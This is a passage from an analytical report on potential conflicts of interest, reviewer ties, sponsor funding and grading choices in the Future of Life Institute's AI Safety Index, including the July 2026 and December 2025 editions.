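In its answer, OpenAI listed the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, as testers with no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency. It added Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio to its list of testers with no governance ties, but did not say that these three were financially independent of it. OpenAI also disclosed that it gives testers free credits to use its models, and argued that these are not a financial incentive because the testers use them mainly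 for the evaluations.

Google DeepMind did not sort its testers this way. It said that it checks their independence and pays them for their time, and that the payments never depend on their conclusions.

The same questions apply to the index's panel, but they need to be asked separately about the nine companies and the institute. The table shows what a reader can learn from the July 2026 report.

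| Question | About the nine companies | About the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Not answerable. The biographies list posts and awards, not income, shares or grants. | Not answerable. The report does not mention pay or grants to reviewers. |
| Governance ties | Partly answerable. No biography lists a board seat or formal post at a graded company. | Partly answerable. No biography lists a post at the institute. |
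| Material commercial dependency | Not answerable. It would take a list of each laboratory's funders and how much each one gives. | Not answerable, for the same reason. |

The two partial answers are weak because the biographies are so short. Robert Trager's, for example, says he regularly advises "government and industry leaders" on technology governance, which could mean either an occasional unpaid conversation or a paid contract with one of the nine companies. The EU's form would have required him to name the organisations, give dates and describe the work.

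The question about dependency needs the most detail. Suppose two reviewers each run a laboratory with a budget of $1 million a year. A graded company gives the first $20,000 in free computing and the second a grant of $400,000. The first would barely notice losing the company's support, while the second would have to lay off staff. A yes-or-no question about financial ties would treat them the same, and a rule against all ties would exclude the first for very little reason. This is presumably why the institute asks companies about financial ties and dependency separately.

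Outsiders could fill in some of the table from other public records. Academics usually name their funders in their papers, and large companies publish the names of their directors. But this takes time and cannot rule out a tie, because only the reviewers know whether they have shares or private consulting work. The institute could collect the answers with little effort. Seven reviewers answering three questions about each of ten organisations (the nine companies and the institute itself) would give 210 answers, most of them presumably "none", which would fit in a table with a row for each reviewer.

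Even a complete table would miss some of the conflicts that the Commission's form covers, because the institute wrote its questions for testing organisations. The questions do not cover past jobs, public positions or lawsuits. A reviewer who had testified for a family suing OpenAI over a suicide could still grade the company's record on suicides after truthfully answering "none" to the three questions about financial ties, governance roles and dependence on its money.

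## What ties do reviewers have to the companies and to the sponsor?

Two of the AI Safety Index's reviewers have ties to a lawsuit against OpenAI, one of the companies they grade. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of breaking promises to keep the company a nonprofit. Stuart Russell testified for Musk as a paid expert. Sneha Revanur's organisation, Encode, filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode for documents. Musk also controls xAI, so the lawsuit is connected to two of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition.

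Reviewers have more documented ties to the Future of Life Institute, mostly grants, than to the companies. None of the documents shows that a tie to either the institute or a company changed a grade.

### Russell's testimony

Russell testified on May 4, 2026, as the only expert Musk's side called on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). Musk's lawyers hired him at $5,000 an hour, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The story does not give the number of hours.

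Grading for the July 2026 edition began on June 3, thirty days after he testified. His three earlier rounds came before the testimony, but neither report gives the date Musk's lawyers hired him, so he may already have been working on the case when he graded companies in November 2025.

Russell's fee came from Musk's side in a lawsuit, not from xAI, so he could truthfully say he had no financial tie to the company. Only a question about expert testimony, like the European Commission's, would reveal the fee.

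Russell's testimony does not fit neatly with the concern that his fee would push him to grade OpenAI harshly and xAI kindly. He listed dangers from discrimination to chatbots that draw users into psychosis, and he said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, which criticises xAI as much as OpenAI. The judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, so he was not there to compare the two companies' safety practices.

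The published scores do not fit it either. xAI's score fell by almost half in the edition that followed his testimony, while OpenAI's barely moved. But these are averages, so one reviewer could still have graded xAI generously. Both companies finished just below a grade boundary. If six people graded every domain, and one of them had given OpenAI 0.3 more in each, its score would have risen by 0.05 to 2.33, which is a C+. The same change would have raised xAI's score to 0.70, the lowest that earns a D-.

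The testimony may well have had no effect on the grades Russell gave the two companies. But the index should have disclosed it, and the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 biography of him covers his professorship, prizes and textbook without mentioning it.

### Encode's brief and OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode asked the court for permission to file its amicus brief, an argument offered to the judge by someone who is not a party to the case, on December 27, 2024, sixteen days after the first edition of the index came out. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) describes the organisation as a network of over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI's did not. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the court accepted Encode's brief but turned down one from former OpenAI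 employees.

Encode supported only the part of Musk's motion that sought to stop OpenAI from restructuring into a for-profit enterprise. OpenAI planned to hand control of its operations to a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Encode argued that a charity's board has a legal duty to put its mission first and that the new company's directors would owe the public no duty at all. It also thought the change would end two safeguards: OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence, and the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity if safety required it.

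This argument overlaps with the index's indicator on legal structure, so a reviewer who grades Governance & Accountability has to judge the arrangement that Encode asked a court to block. Revanur has graded three times since the filing. She is a likely choice for this domain because she is the only advocate on the panel, which has a single governance academic.

OpenAI responded to Encode in early August 2025 with two subpoenas, one to the organisation and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state law on AI transparency that Encode supported. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he called this intimidation. OpenAI also asked for documents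 on any part Musk had played in founding Encode, according to a San Francisco Standard story that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #15*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

OpenAI suspected that competitors were funding some of its critics. Revanur replied that Encode wants the technology to be developed "transparently and responsibly" and called any suggestion to the contrary false, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The targeted groups denied ties to Musk or to Meta, which the index also grades. Encode had already told the court that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for the brief. That statement doesn't cover the rest of Encode's budget, but no document in the case shows that Musk or Meta funded Encode.

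A shareholder gains when a company's grade rises, but Encode was not seeking damages and would not have earned anything from a low grade for OpenAI. Poor marks for OpenAI's governance would, however, have supported what Encode told the court. Revanur might also reasonably resent a company that sent a process server to her colleague's home, and any resentment could affect how she graded OpenAI. She had less apparent reason to favour xAI, since Encode backed Musk on one legal question and its argument, that a charity should control this technology, would not reflect well on a commercial company.

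OpenAI's scores show no sign of retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave the company 1.32, before both the brief and the subpoenas. Its score had risen to 2.31 by December 2025, four months after the subpoenas. The institute changed its indicators in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, and the average could have risen even if Revanur graded strictly.

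A rule on litigation should treat the brief and the subpoenas differently. Encode chose to file the brief, and the institute could fairly ask a reviewer whose organisation has taken a side in a company's court case not to grade that company's legal structure. It should be much slower to act on a subpoena. If a subpoena were enough to disqualify a reviewer, a company could remove a critic from the panel by sending her one.

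### Grants, shares and paid advice from companies

Ordinary commercial ties have not been checked for any of the eleven reviewers, so they may or may not exist. Such ties include research grants or gifts from a graded company, shares in one, and paid advice to one. Outsiders could readily trace only the grants.

The institute itself has had a link to a graded company through its board. Victoria Krakovna, one of its five directors, signed a 2023 statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, which listed her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The institute's list of directors does not give their other jobs, so it is unclear whether she still works there. She has not graded for the index, and there is no sign that she had any other role in it. But because the institute designs the index, its directors' ties to the nine companies belong in a declaration as much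 as the reviewers' do.

### Grants from the institute

Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists no reviewer among the institute's directors or staff. The page covers only current posts and has no section for scientific advisers, so it cannot rule out past or informal roles. Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell* is a short profile in which Russell answers questions about why he cares about AI existential safety. It appears to be part of the community of researchers that the institute runs on that subject. This is a very weak tie, since it shows little more than a shared interest.

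The grants are more substantial. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) lists a recommended $250,000 for Encode in general support, which the recipient can spend on anything, including salaries. The page dates from February 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* also lists the grant, and Revanur first graded companies in 2024.

Russell heads a larger recipient, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit that promotes research and tries to shape policy. According to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, he chaired the steering committee that led to its creation, starting in May 2024, and it became a legal entity that November. That was a month before the first index. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* names him as president at the association's first conference in February 2025, and he was still president pro tempore in January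 2026, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026).

The institute recommended $1.85 million for the association in its 2024 round, according to Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025). The institute's 2026 page of the same name lists a second grant of $1.95 million. That page is dated July 17, 2026, ten days after Axios covered the latest index, but Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes the grant among the 2025 awards. The two grants total $3.8 million, all for general support.

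The association is not Russell's university laboratory, and these pages don't show whether it pays him. But it received $1.85 million around the time of its incorporation, so it probably depended heavily on the donor, and its president would have an obvious reason to keep that donor happy. The same is probably true of Encode, although we would need both organisations' accounts to judge how much they depend on the institute.

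The sponsor also contributed a smaller sum, $23,000, to a grant to Mila, the institute of Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The grant was part of a 2024 funding round for research on hardware-based safeguards for AI chips, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which ran the round. The contribution seems very unlikely to influence anyone's view of Meta or DeepSeek.

The institute's two annual lists leave out grants awarded through its open calls for proposals, through which a university laboratory would more likely be funded. "None found" in the table below therefore means only that no grant to the reviewer's organisation appears in these lists.

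### A funder on both sides

Jaan Tallinn is a director of the institute and also one of the largest private funders of AI safety work. His AI safety grants go to many of the organisations where the reviewers work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list gives the recipient, amount and purpose of most of these grants.

| Reviewer | Editions graded | From the institute | From Tallinn, through the fund |
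|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | All four | $3.8m to the association he heads (2024–2025) | $1.05m to a project supporting his Berkeley centre (2021–2023) |
| Revanur | All four | $250,000 to Encode (2024) | $566,000 to Encode (2024–2025) |
| Krueger | All four | $23,000 to Mila (2024) | $1m to his former Cambridge group (2021); $4m to Mila (2024) |
| Maharaj | All four | $23,000 to Mila (2024) | $4m to Mila (2024) |
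| Bengio | Dec 2024 | $23,000 to Mila (2024) | $4m to Mila (2024) |
| Trager | Jul 2026 | None found | $311,000 to his Oxford initiative (2025); $1.58m to the Centre for the Governance of AI (2025–2026) |
| Li | Dec 2025, Jul 2026 | None found | Unclear |
| Newman | Dec 2024 to Dec 2025 | None found | None under her initiative's name |
| Hadfield-Menell | Jul and Dec 2025 | None found | None found |
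| Kasirzadeh | Dec 2024 | None found | None found |
| Zeng | Dec 2025, Jul 2026 | None found | None found |

Some of these entries are much closer to the reviewer than others. The $1 million in 2021 was for Krueger's own research group, but it came more than three years before he first graded for the index. The Mila grant supported a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, and the fund's list does not say which researchers benefited. Robert Trager is international governance lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but he does not run it. (The centre's figure includes additional sums that the fund marks separately.)

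Two of the blanks are uncertain. The fund recorded a $309,000 grant in 2022 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Sharon Li works, but it named no laboratory, so the grant may have had nothing to do with her. Several grants went to groups at Berkeley other than Jessica Newman's, and a grant to a larger centre would not be listed under the name of an initiative inside it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell has a different kind of link, since he works at MIT, where Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, has his research group, though two professors at a university that size may barely know each other.

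By this count, five of the seven reviewers in July 2026 led or belonged to an organisation that received money from the institute, Tallinn or both, as did five of the seven in December 2024.

Tallinn's grants are his own, not the institute's. No document suggests that he picks reviewers or discusses grades with them, and most of the recipients would probably have existed without him. The more realistic concern is that he funds people whose account of the problem he finds convincing, and the institute he helps direct looks for reviewers among similar experts. The panel could then agree with its sponsor about which practices matter without anyone pressuring the reviewers.

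He has also funded groups that supply the index's evidence. SaferAI, which provides the indicators and evidence on safety frameworks, received $620,000 between 2022 and 2025, including a sum listed separately. AI Lab Watch, the source of the list of companies' safety research, received $371,000 in 2025. In 2026 he also funded METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, three of the outside testers that OpenAI named in its survey answers. A reviewer might therefore read a grading sheet in which the testers, the rater of safety frameworks and her own employer all had the same donor. These groups' errors could still be independent, but the groups are not unconnected sources.

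### Independence from both

Reviewers who avoid company money find it harder to avoid philanthropic money. AI safety research costs a lot in salaries and computing, and a professor who turns down grants from Google and OpenAI has to find the money elsewhere. Governments provide some of it, but much of the rest comes from a few donors with strong views on AI risk. The fund's 2026 round alone lists more than a hundred grants. A rule excluding anyone whose organisation had received money from Tallinn would remove at least five of the seven current reviewers, and the institute might then have to replace them with people whose laboratories depend on the companies.

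A single grant can tie a reviewer to both the companies and the sponsor. The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, had backing from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as from Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association those four companies founded. A researcher with a grant from this fund would have ties to three graded companies and to a director of the index's sponsor. Atoosa Kasirzadeh held a separate Schmidt Sciences fellowship when she graded the first edition, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Major AI Companies Have Significant Safety Gaps*. That fellowship tied her to one of the fund's philanthropic backers, but not to the companies.

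Company ties and sponsor ties would also distort the grades in different ways. A reviewer who owns shares in Anthropic has a reason to grade it above the other companies, which would distort the ranking. A reviewer who wants to please the institute has no particular reason to favor one company. If she changed her grades at all, she would probably mark every company more harshly, which would lower the grades but leave the ranking roughly the same. The institute's grants therefore give readers more reason to question whether the best company deserves a C+ than whether Anthropic is ahead of xAI. Sponsor ties could still affect the ranking on indicators where the institute has its own stake, such as the one for endorsing its statement on superintelligence.

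By that reasoning, Russell's testimony deserves more attention than his association's $3.8 million, even though his fee was almost certainly far smaller. The testimony concerned OpenAI and xAI, which were rivals in the case, and he gave it a month before he graded. He could have skipped those two and graded the other seven. In a domain with six graders, OpenAI and xAI would still have had five each. The grants call for disclosure more than exclusion, because the institute could hardly find a replacement who knew the subject as well as Russell and had no link to anyone who funds it.

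Reviewers from outside this circle can have other ties. Yi Zeng is the only member of the July 2026 panel for whom the lists show no grant from the institute and no grant from Tallinn to his university. But he has sat on a Chinese government committee, and three of the graded companies answer to that government. The institute could also recruit people who have inspected aircraft or nuclear plants or audited banks, and whose income has nothing to do with AI. They would need more help with the technical evidence and more detailed explanations in the grading sheets.

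## Does sponsorship by an advocacy organisation shape the grades?

The Future of Life Institute's choices probably make the AI Safety Index stricter than it would be under a sponsor with no cause to promote, but they seem to have little effect on which companies score highest. The choice that looks most partisan, grading companies on whether they endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence, can change a company's score only slightly. Less conspicuous choices matter more, especially giving existential risk a sixth of the grade.

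### What the institute campaigns for, and who pays for it

The Future of Life Institute's two best-known campaigns both call for a halt to some AI development. In a 2023 open letter, it asked AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that would greatly outperform people at almost every mental task) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. In its July 2026 grading sheets, the institute writes that the companies it assesses aim to build this kind of system, so it is grading them on how safely they pursue something it wants prohibited until those conditions are met.

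The Future of Life Institute also intends the index to influence policy. In December 2025, it wrote that comparing its findings with existing rules would help policymakers identify "where further regulatory action or mandatory reporting may be most needed". Many good scorecards have a similar purpose. But poor grades make a better case for regulation than good ones, so if the institute's interests affect the results at all, they probably lower the grades.

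No AI company pays for the index. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, the institute takes no money from governments, large technology companies or anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the donors it would refuse. Musk provided seed money for its first research grants soon after its founding in 2014. Any influence he may still have had did not prevent xAI from receiving a failing grade in July 2026.

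Most of the institute's money comes from an unconditional donation made in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Part of it now serves as an endowment. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the gift at $665.8 million, while Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy And $500M Donation* puts it at $500 million. The gift was in cryptocurrency, so the difference may come from when each source valued it. Other donations are much smaller. The institute reported an income of $624,714 for 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, and $600,000 of that came from one person. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists earlier grants of $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

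In 2025 the institute spent $46.2 million, mostly from its endowment. This included $26.7 million on grants, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5.0 million on staff. The accounts do not give a separate figure for the index.

The institute says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. His own comments support this, since a donor who controlled the institute would have little need to criticise it in public. Ergin reports that he disagrees with its recent turn to political action and regulation and would prefer open-source defensive technology. In EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he stresses that giving money did not involve him in its policies.

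With an endowment of this size, the institute does not have to please a company or a donor to keep publishing the index, but no funder is in a position to demand a more neutral design either. The conflict to look for is therefore intellectual, since the institute has strong convictions about what AI companies should do and decides what the index measures.

### Endorsing the institute's own statement

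The institute added the Superintelligence Statement to the index in December 2025, within weeks of publishing it. It described this as one of three new indicators of companies' participation in "key global voluntary commitments". The other two cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Governments or public authorities were behind both, while the institute wrote the Statement.

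The institute disclosed in the December method section that the Statement was "issued by FLI", but omitted this from the entry that reviewers read when they graded the companies. In that entry, it described the Statement as an open letter with wide support among politicians of different parties, businesses, religious leaders and researchers. It argued that endorsement matters because it commits people publicly to restraint and puts global safety ahead of competition. It gave no arguments against signing, such as that a ban might be unenforceable or might favour the countries that ignore it.

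The July 2026 entry has the same wording. In Z.ai's entry for a different indicator in those sheets, the institute does refer to "the FLI's superintelligence statement". The reviewers work in a small field and almost certainly knew whose statement it was, but a sponsor that asks reviewers to grade companies on its own petition should say in the entry itself that the petition is its own.

The entry records signatures by employees as well as by companies. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of the three companies' leaders had. These counts are the same in both editions, so the institute may not have rechecked them. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed. The institute lists no signatures for the other five companies.

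The indicator can affect the overall score only slightly. It is one of ten in Information Sharing, which is one of six domains. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, it would account for a sixtieth of the overall score. The highest grade is 4.3, so getting an A+ instead of an F on this indicator would raise the overall score by 4.3/60, or about 0.07. That could change the letter grade of a company just below a boundary, as OpenAI was in July 2026, but with one exception it could not change the order of the top six companies.

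The exception is Z.ai, which finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had its chief executive's signature, while Alibaba Cloud had none. The institute listed the signature twice, once under the Statement and again under the indicator for how openly leaders discuss extreme risks. A little credit for it would have been enough to put Z.ai ahead. But Z.ai, unlike Alibaba Cloud, also answered the institute's survey, and the companies differ in other ways, so outsiders cannot tell what decided fifth place.

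Reviewers can weight the indicators unequally, and they seem to have given little weight to the one on the Statement. Anthropic scored 3.74 for Information Sharing in December 2025. If reviewers had weighted the ten indicators equally and given Anthropic nothing for the Statement, it would have needed to average 4.16, above an A, on the other nine. That is hard to believe, because the institute had listed several gaps in Anthropic's disclosures, including the lack of a public framework for reporting serious incidents. The reviewers must have either mostly ignored the Statement or given Anthropic considerable credit for the six employees who signed it. Z.ai's Information Sharing grade also fell from C- to D in July 2026, although its chief executive's signature still counted.

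Two other indicators in the domain also depend on what a company believes or supports. One covers whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and the other covers its positions on AI safety laws. If the indicators are weighted equally, the three together could move the overall score by about 0.2. Under the domain's grading scale, an A requires a company to disclose a great deal and to campaign "publicly and legislatively" for stronger safety standards. The criteria for an F include messaging that "misleads the public on risk".

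A company's lobbying is reasonable to grade, since a company that publishes good safety documents while working to defeat safety laws may do more harm than good. The indicator on extreme risks is harder to defend as a measure of safety practice. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", and the institute included this in the evidence for Mistral's grade. He is misleading the public if the institute is right about the risks, but if he is right, a good scorecard would not mark him down for being candid. A reader who sees only Mistral's D- for "Information Sharing" in the results table would not know that the grade took into account lobbying and statements about extreme risks.

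### Answering the institute's survey

The institute gives no reason for including its own survey as an indicator. For most indicators in the July 2026 sheets, it explains why the practice matters, but the survey entry has only a one-sentence definition and a list of which companies replied. In December 2025, the institute listed completing the survey among the progress highlights for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and urged Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete it.

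Meta answered the next survey, and xAI, which had answered in December, did not. Meta's Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D. With equal weights, the survey accounts for at most 0.43 points of the domain score. xAI lost more than 0.7 points, so the survey alone cannot explain its fall. Meta may have gained as little as 0.3 points, which the survey alone could explain. But Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and reviewers noticed a change in how its new leaders talked about risk.

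The answers probably matter more as evidence for other indicators. Meta does not publish its full whistleblowing policy, for example, so its answers gave the reviewers evidence on governance they would not otherwise have had.

Replying to a questionnaire is some evidence of openness, and outsiders benefit because the institute publishes the answers. It would still be better to use the answers as evidence and give no credit for replying. A company with excellent public documents could then ignore the survey without losing marks.

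### Evidence from other safety nonprofits

Four other nonprofits contribute to the index: SaferAI, AI Lab Watch, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Safety. The Center for AI Safety provided benchmarks for Current Harms and ran them on the companies' newest models for the December 2025 edition. AI Lab Watch had last updated its list of safety research in September 2025, so the institute added later papers and the companies missing from it.

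If the domains are weighted equally, and so are the indicators within each domain, the indicators that these four groups contributed to make up about 27% of the overall score. SaferAI's four indicators make up a whole domain, or 16.7% of the score. AI Lab Watch and the AI Whistleblower Initiative each contributed to one indicator in a four-indicator domain, or 4.2% each, and the Center for AI Safety contributed one of the nine indicators in Current Harms, or 1.9%. The institute's own survey and Statement account for another 3.3%.

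All four groups work to make AI safer or to help people who raise concerns about it, so they probably share some of the institute's assumptions about which practices matter. The Center for AI Safety organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the institute lists company leaders' signatures on it as evidence in the Information Sharing domain.

Benchmarks from the Center, an advocacy group, replaced two indicators from robustness tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the technology company Cisco. The institute explained that the older tests were one-off exercises that it could not repeat on new models, which is a good reason. A neutral organisation that tracks this material in as much detail would be hard to find. SaferAI's evidence comes from documents that the companies published, so anyone who suspects it of slanting a summary can check the original.

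The institute wrote the evidence on existential safety strategies itself, and its own views are more visible there. It begins the entry for each of the three leading companies by stating that it found no explicit strategy for controlling advanced AI. The material that reviewers use to grade Anthropic also includes the institute's opinion that the company has "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race". The sheet has a separate column for a "quantitative safety plan", meaning numerical limits on the chance that a company loses control of its AI, and the institute found no such plan at any of the three.

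Some of this language reappears in the published results. The institute quotes a verdict that the three leaders have "no explicit safety strategy", and reports that several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement". The reviewers are experts who may well have held these views for years, so the similar wording does not show that the sheets persuaded them. But the institute could easily remove the doubt by keeping its own opinions out of the evidence. The same entries also include points in the companies' favour, such as OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to a fund for independent alignment research.

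### A sixth of the grade for existential safety

The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover plans for existential risk, but it includes the subject because it believes such planning has become a pressing need. Each company's grade in this domain is its lowest or tied for its lowest, so including the domain lowers every overall score.

The table shows how the top four companies would have scored in July 2026 without the Existential Safety domain. The institute published only letters for the domains, so the third and fourth columns use the lowest number for each letter. That makes them too low, as the difference between the second and third columns shows. The last column is more reliable. Its values come from multiplying a company's published overall score by six to get the total of its domain scores, subtracting the range of values that its Existential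 Safety letter allows, and dividing by five.

| Company | Published score | Rebuilt from letters | Rebuilt without Existential Safety | Possible range without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.85–2.93 (B-) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.40–2.48 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.15–2.21 (C) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.44–1.58 (D+) |

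Without this domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would each go up a letter grade, and the order would stay the same. The institute published numerical domain scores for December 2025, so we can calculate that edition's result exactly. Anthropic would have gone from 2.67 to 2.96, which is also a B-. Both reports stress that no company scored above a C+, which would not be true of either edition if this domain were left out.

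A milder change would keep the domain but weight all 37 indicators equally. Recalculating the July 2026 scores this way from the letter grades raises Anthropic's score from 2.55 to 2.68 and leaves the top four in the same order.

These points don't justify dropping the Existential Safety domain. Companies that say they intend to build superintelligence can reasonably expect a grade for how they plan to control it. A different sponsor might not have been more lenient, either. A group that campaigns on privacy, discrimination or the environment might have replaced Existential Safety with a domain on which the companies did just as badly. The institute admits that its Current Harms domain probably understates the harm that AI is already doing.

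The choice of reviewers could have an even larger effect. If the institute unintentionally tended to invite people who grade one step more strictly than a typical expert, every grade above an F would be about 0.3 lower, and so would Anthropic's overall score. That is more than four times the largest effect the Statement could have with equal weights. Measuring the panel's strictness would require other experts to grade the same sheets.

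### Writing the headline findings

The Future of Life Institute also decides which of the panel's views to emphasise. In the conclusion to the July 2026 report, it writes that panelists want companies to keep their commitments, "above all, the promise to pause", and adds that a company should honour this promise whatever its competitors do. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so its summary of the panel's views is very close to its own position.

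In the detailed findings, individual reviewers comment on the weakening of pause commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI, and it is fair to hold companies to promises they made voluntarily. But the published comments do not show that reviewers considered this more important than, say, the lack of independent audits, which they also criticised repeatedly. The words "above all" could have come from the panel or the institute.

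The findings on military use are a clearer case. The institute reports in the executive summary that reviewers flagged "the industry's pivot to military AI use" as an emerging risk. But the reviewers had explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, and the institute itself had compiled the evidence about the rest of the industry.

One of the discrepancies makes the leading companies look better than their grades. According to the summary, no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. This looks like a mistake. The institute's key findings do not mention that Anthropic and OpenAI both rose from a D to a D+ in that domain.

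### What medicine has learned about sponsors

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship much more closely than anyone has studied AI scorecards. The main review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, most of which compared drug or device studies sponsored by a manufacturer with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

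The sponsored studies did about as well as independent ones on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment), so poor methods did not explain the difference. A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run study by choosing a favourable question, such as how its drug compares with a weak rival. Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies were less likely than independent ones to draw conclusions that agreed with their results.

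*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of expert opinion, which is closer to what a review panel produces. The studies covered clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Documents by authors with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the treatment (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The estimates for each type of document were less certain, and the interval for guidelines ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so there may be no effect for guidelines.

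These numbers do not apply to the index. A drug company profits when its own product looks good, so researchers know which result it wants and can count how often studies it sponsors produce that result. The institute does not sell a product and has no obvious favourite among the nine companies. The index also has only four editions and one sponsor, whereas the reviews compare hundreds of sponsored and independent studies.

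The mechanism probably applies to scorecards too. Experience in medicine suggests that careful grading procedures, such as outside reviewers and confidential grades, do not cancel out the effect of the sponsor's earlier choice of questions. The finding about conclusions is also relevant, because the institute writes the summary of other people's judgements.

There is much less evidence about sponsors and experts whose interest is a belief rather than money. The closest evidence in the BMJ review is a single study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the interval (0.92 to 4.77) includes the possibility of no difference. Radiologists may recommend screening because they earn money from it, because they believe in it or because they know the most about it. Likewise, the institute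 may be strict about existential risk because it campaigns on the issue or because it has thought about it for longer than most.

### The institute's defence

The institute can answer much of this criticism by pointing to its procedures. Outside experts assign the grades and choose how to weight the indicators, so they can disregard any they consider unfair. Judging by the Information Sharing evidence, they probably did this with the Statement. The institute also invites them to comment on its methods on the grading form, and it has published at least one unflattering reply, in which a reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

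The institute's second defence is that it publishes the evidence, including the grading sheets and the companies' survey answers. The arithmetic in this section would be impossible without that material. The institute also printed the entry for its own Statement, which a sponsor that wanted to hide its influence would not have done. Readers can use the published evidence to find a slanted summary, but usually only after the press has reported the grades.

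The institute's procedures are weakest on corrections by the companies. The survey lets a company add information and explain its policies before grading, and in 2025 the companies had from October 13 to October 31 to reply. But the institute's account of its method includes no stage at which companies can check what it has written about them, and the schedule leaves little time for one. For the December 2025 scorecard, the institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8 and sent the sheets to reviewers two days later. For the July 2026 scorecard, it did both on June 3.

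The institute could fix this by sending each company its entries a week before grading and publishing any corrections it rejected, with its reasons. Under that process, Anthropic could have objected to the remark about leading the superintelligence race, and the reviewers would have seen the objection next to the claim.

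## Do reviewers' public views on AI risk shape the grades?

Nine of the eleven people who have graded companies for the AI Safety Index signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. As a group they are probably more worried than the average AI researcher, though many researchers also take that risk seriously. Outsiders cannot tell whether this worry has lowered any grade. If it has, the effect is most likely in Existential Safety, where reviewers have to judge whether a company's plans are good enough. The worry probably has not changed which companies rank highest.

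### What the reviewers have signed

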